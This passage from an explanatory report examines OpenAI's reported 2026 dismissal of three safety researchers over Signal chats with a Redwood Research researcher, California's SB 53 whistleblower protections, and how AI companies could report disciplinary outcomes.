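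More details emerged later in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes the suspected leak as involving model designs. It also places the dismissals after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, although the dismissals became public eight days before the arrest.

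According to a September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI had given information about the Hugging Face incident to both METR and Redwood. But that does not mean employees could send Greenblatt anything they chose. To judge the messages, a reviewer would need to know what OpenAI had authorised the three to share, with whom and through which channels.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side, since many people use that setting for ordinary privacy but someone hiding a leak would also use it. If the messages are gone, they can't prove a leak or clear the researchers. A written rule requiring staff to discuss audits only in channels the company archives would avoid this problem, and breaking it would be a violation whatever the messages contained.

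The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, while OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information. Both could be true if OpenAI's policies treat some material as sensitive but not confidential, or if the violation consisted of using an unapproved channel.

There is too little public information to judge the case. If Korbak's account is complete, he did his job and should have received no penalty. If OpenAI is right that there was a pattern of knowing violations, dismissal could be a reasonable response. The company's process is easier to question. If Korbak's description is accurate, he was told the reason only verbally, and a security guard walked him out. OpenAI has not said publicly whether different people investigated and decided, or whether the three could appeal. It may have kept careful internal records and withheld details to protect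 their privacy.

The three employees wrote that their abrupt dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible but hard to measure, because a drop in internal complaints could mean that staff are afraid or have less to complain about. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI has since named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, so it has not ended that work.

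Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats tried to change that in this case with a letter to OpenAI dated 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. An answer to that last question would help show whether OpenAI responds consistently, although a fair comparison would also need cases in which staff shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.

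### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so the law probably would not protect an unauthorised disclosure to METR or Redwood. The law might apply if an employee had raised such a danger internally and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway, which would be much easier to provide if it had recorded its reasons in writing and could point to comparable past cases.

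The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A contractor, or a product engineer who finds evidence of such a risk, probably would not qualify. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of law to the government or a superior. It is less useful for reporting practices that are dangerous but legal, which may include much of what worries safety researchers.

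US trade secrets law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. None of these laws gives employees a general right to publish confidential information about AI risks. In 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to voluntarily grant something close to such a right. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), their open letter urged companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

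Unauthorised fine-tuning is much harder to defend as whistleblowing, because changing a model discloses nothing. An engineer who suspects that a company has weakened a model's safeguards could describe the evidence to a regulator without retraining the model.

### Penalties in the published cases

The published penalties range up to Ding's prison sentence and are not proportional to the apparent harm. xAI announced no penalty for the employee whose change to Grok affected the public, whereas ByteDance dismissed and sued its intern over damage to a research project. Samsung has not published the results of its disciplinary investigations.

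Comparisons within one company are more informative, but there are very few. OpenAI also dismissed a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024 over an alleged leak. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* discusses his account, in which he shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback after checking it for sensitive material. He says the company told him that he was being fired rather than warned because of an earlier memo he had sent to the board criticising its security. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

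The 2024 and 2026 cases both ended in dismissal after alleged disclosures to outside researchers, so OpenAI may be applying the same strict rule to everyone. It may also be stricter with employees who criticise its safety or security. The two cases don't show which explanation is right, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it treats, for example, a popular product manager who tells a friend about an unreleased model.

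Companies have good reasons to keep individual disciplinary files private, but they could publish totals. A yearly table could show the number of confirmed violations by type, the range of penalties, and the outcomes for senior staff, junior staff and contractors, with small groups combined to protect privacy. The engineering company Siemens already reports how many employees it disciplines each year for compliance violations and how many of them it dismisses.
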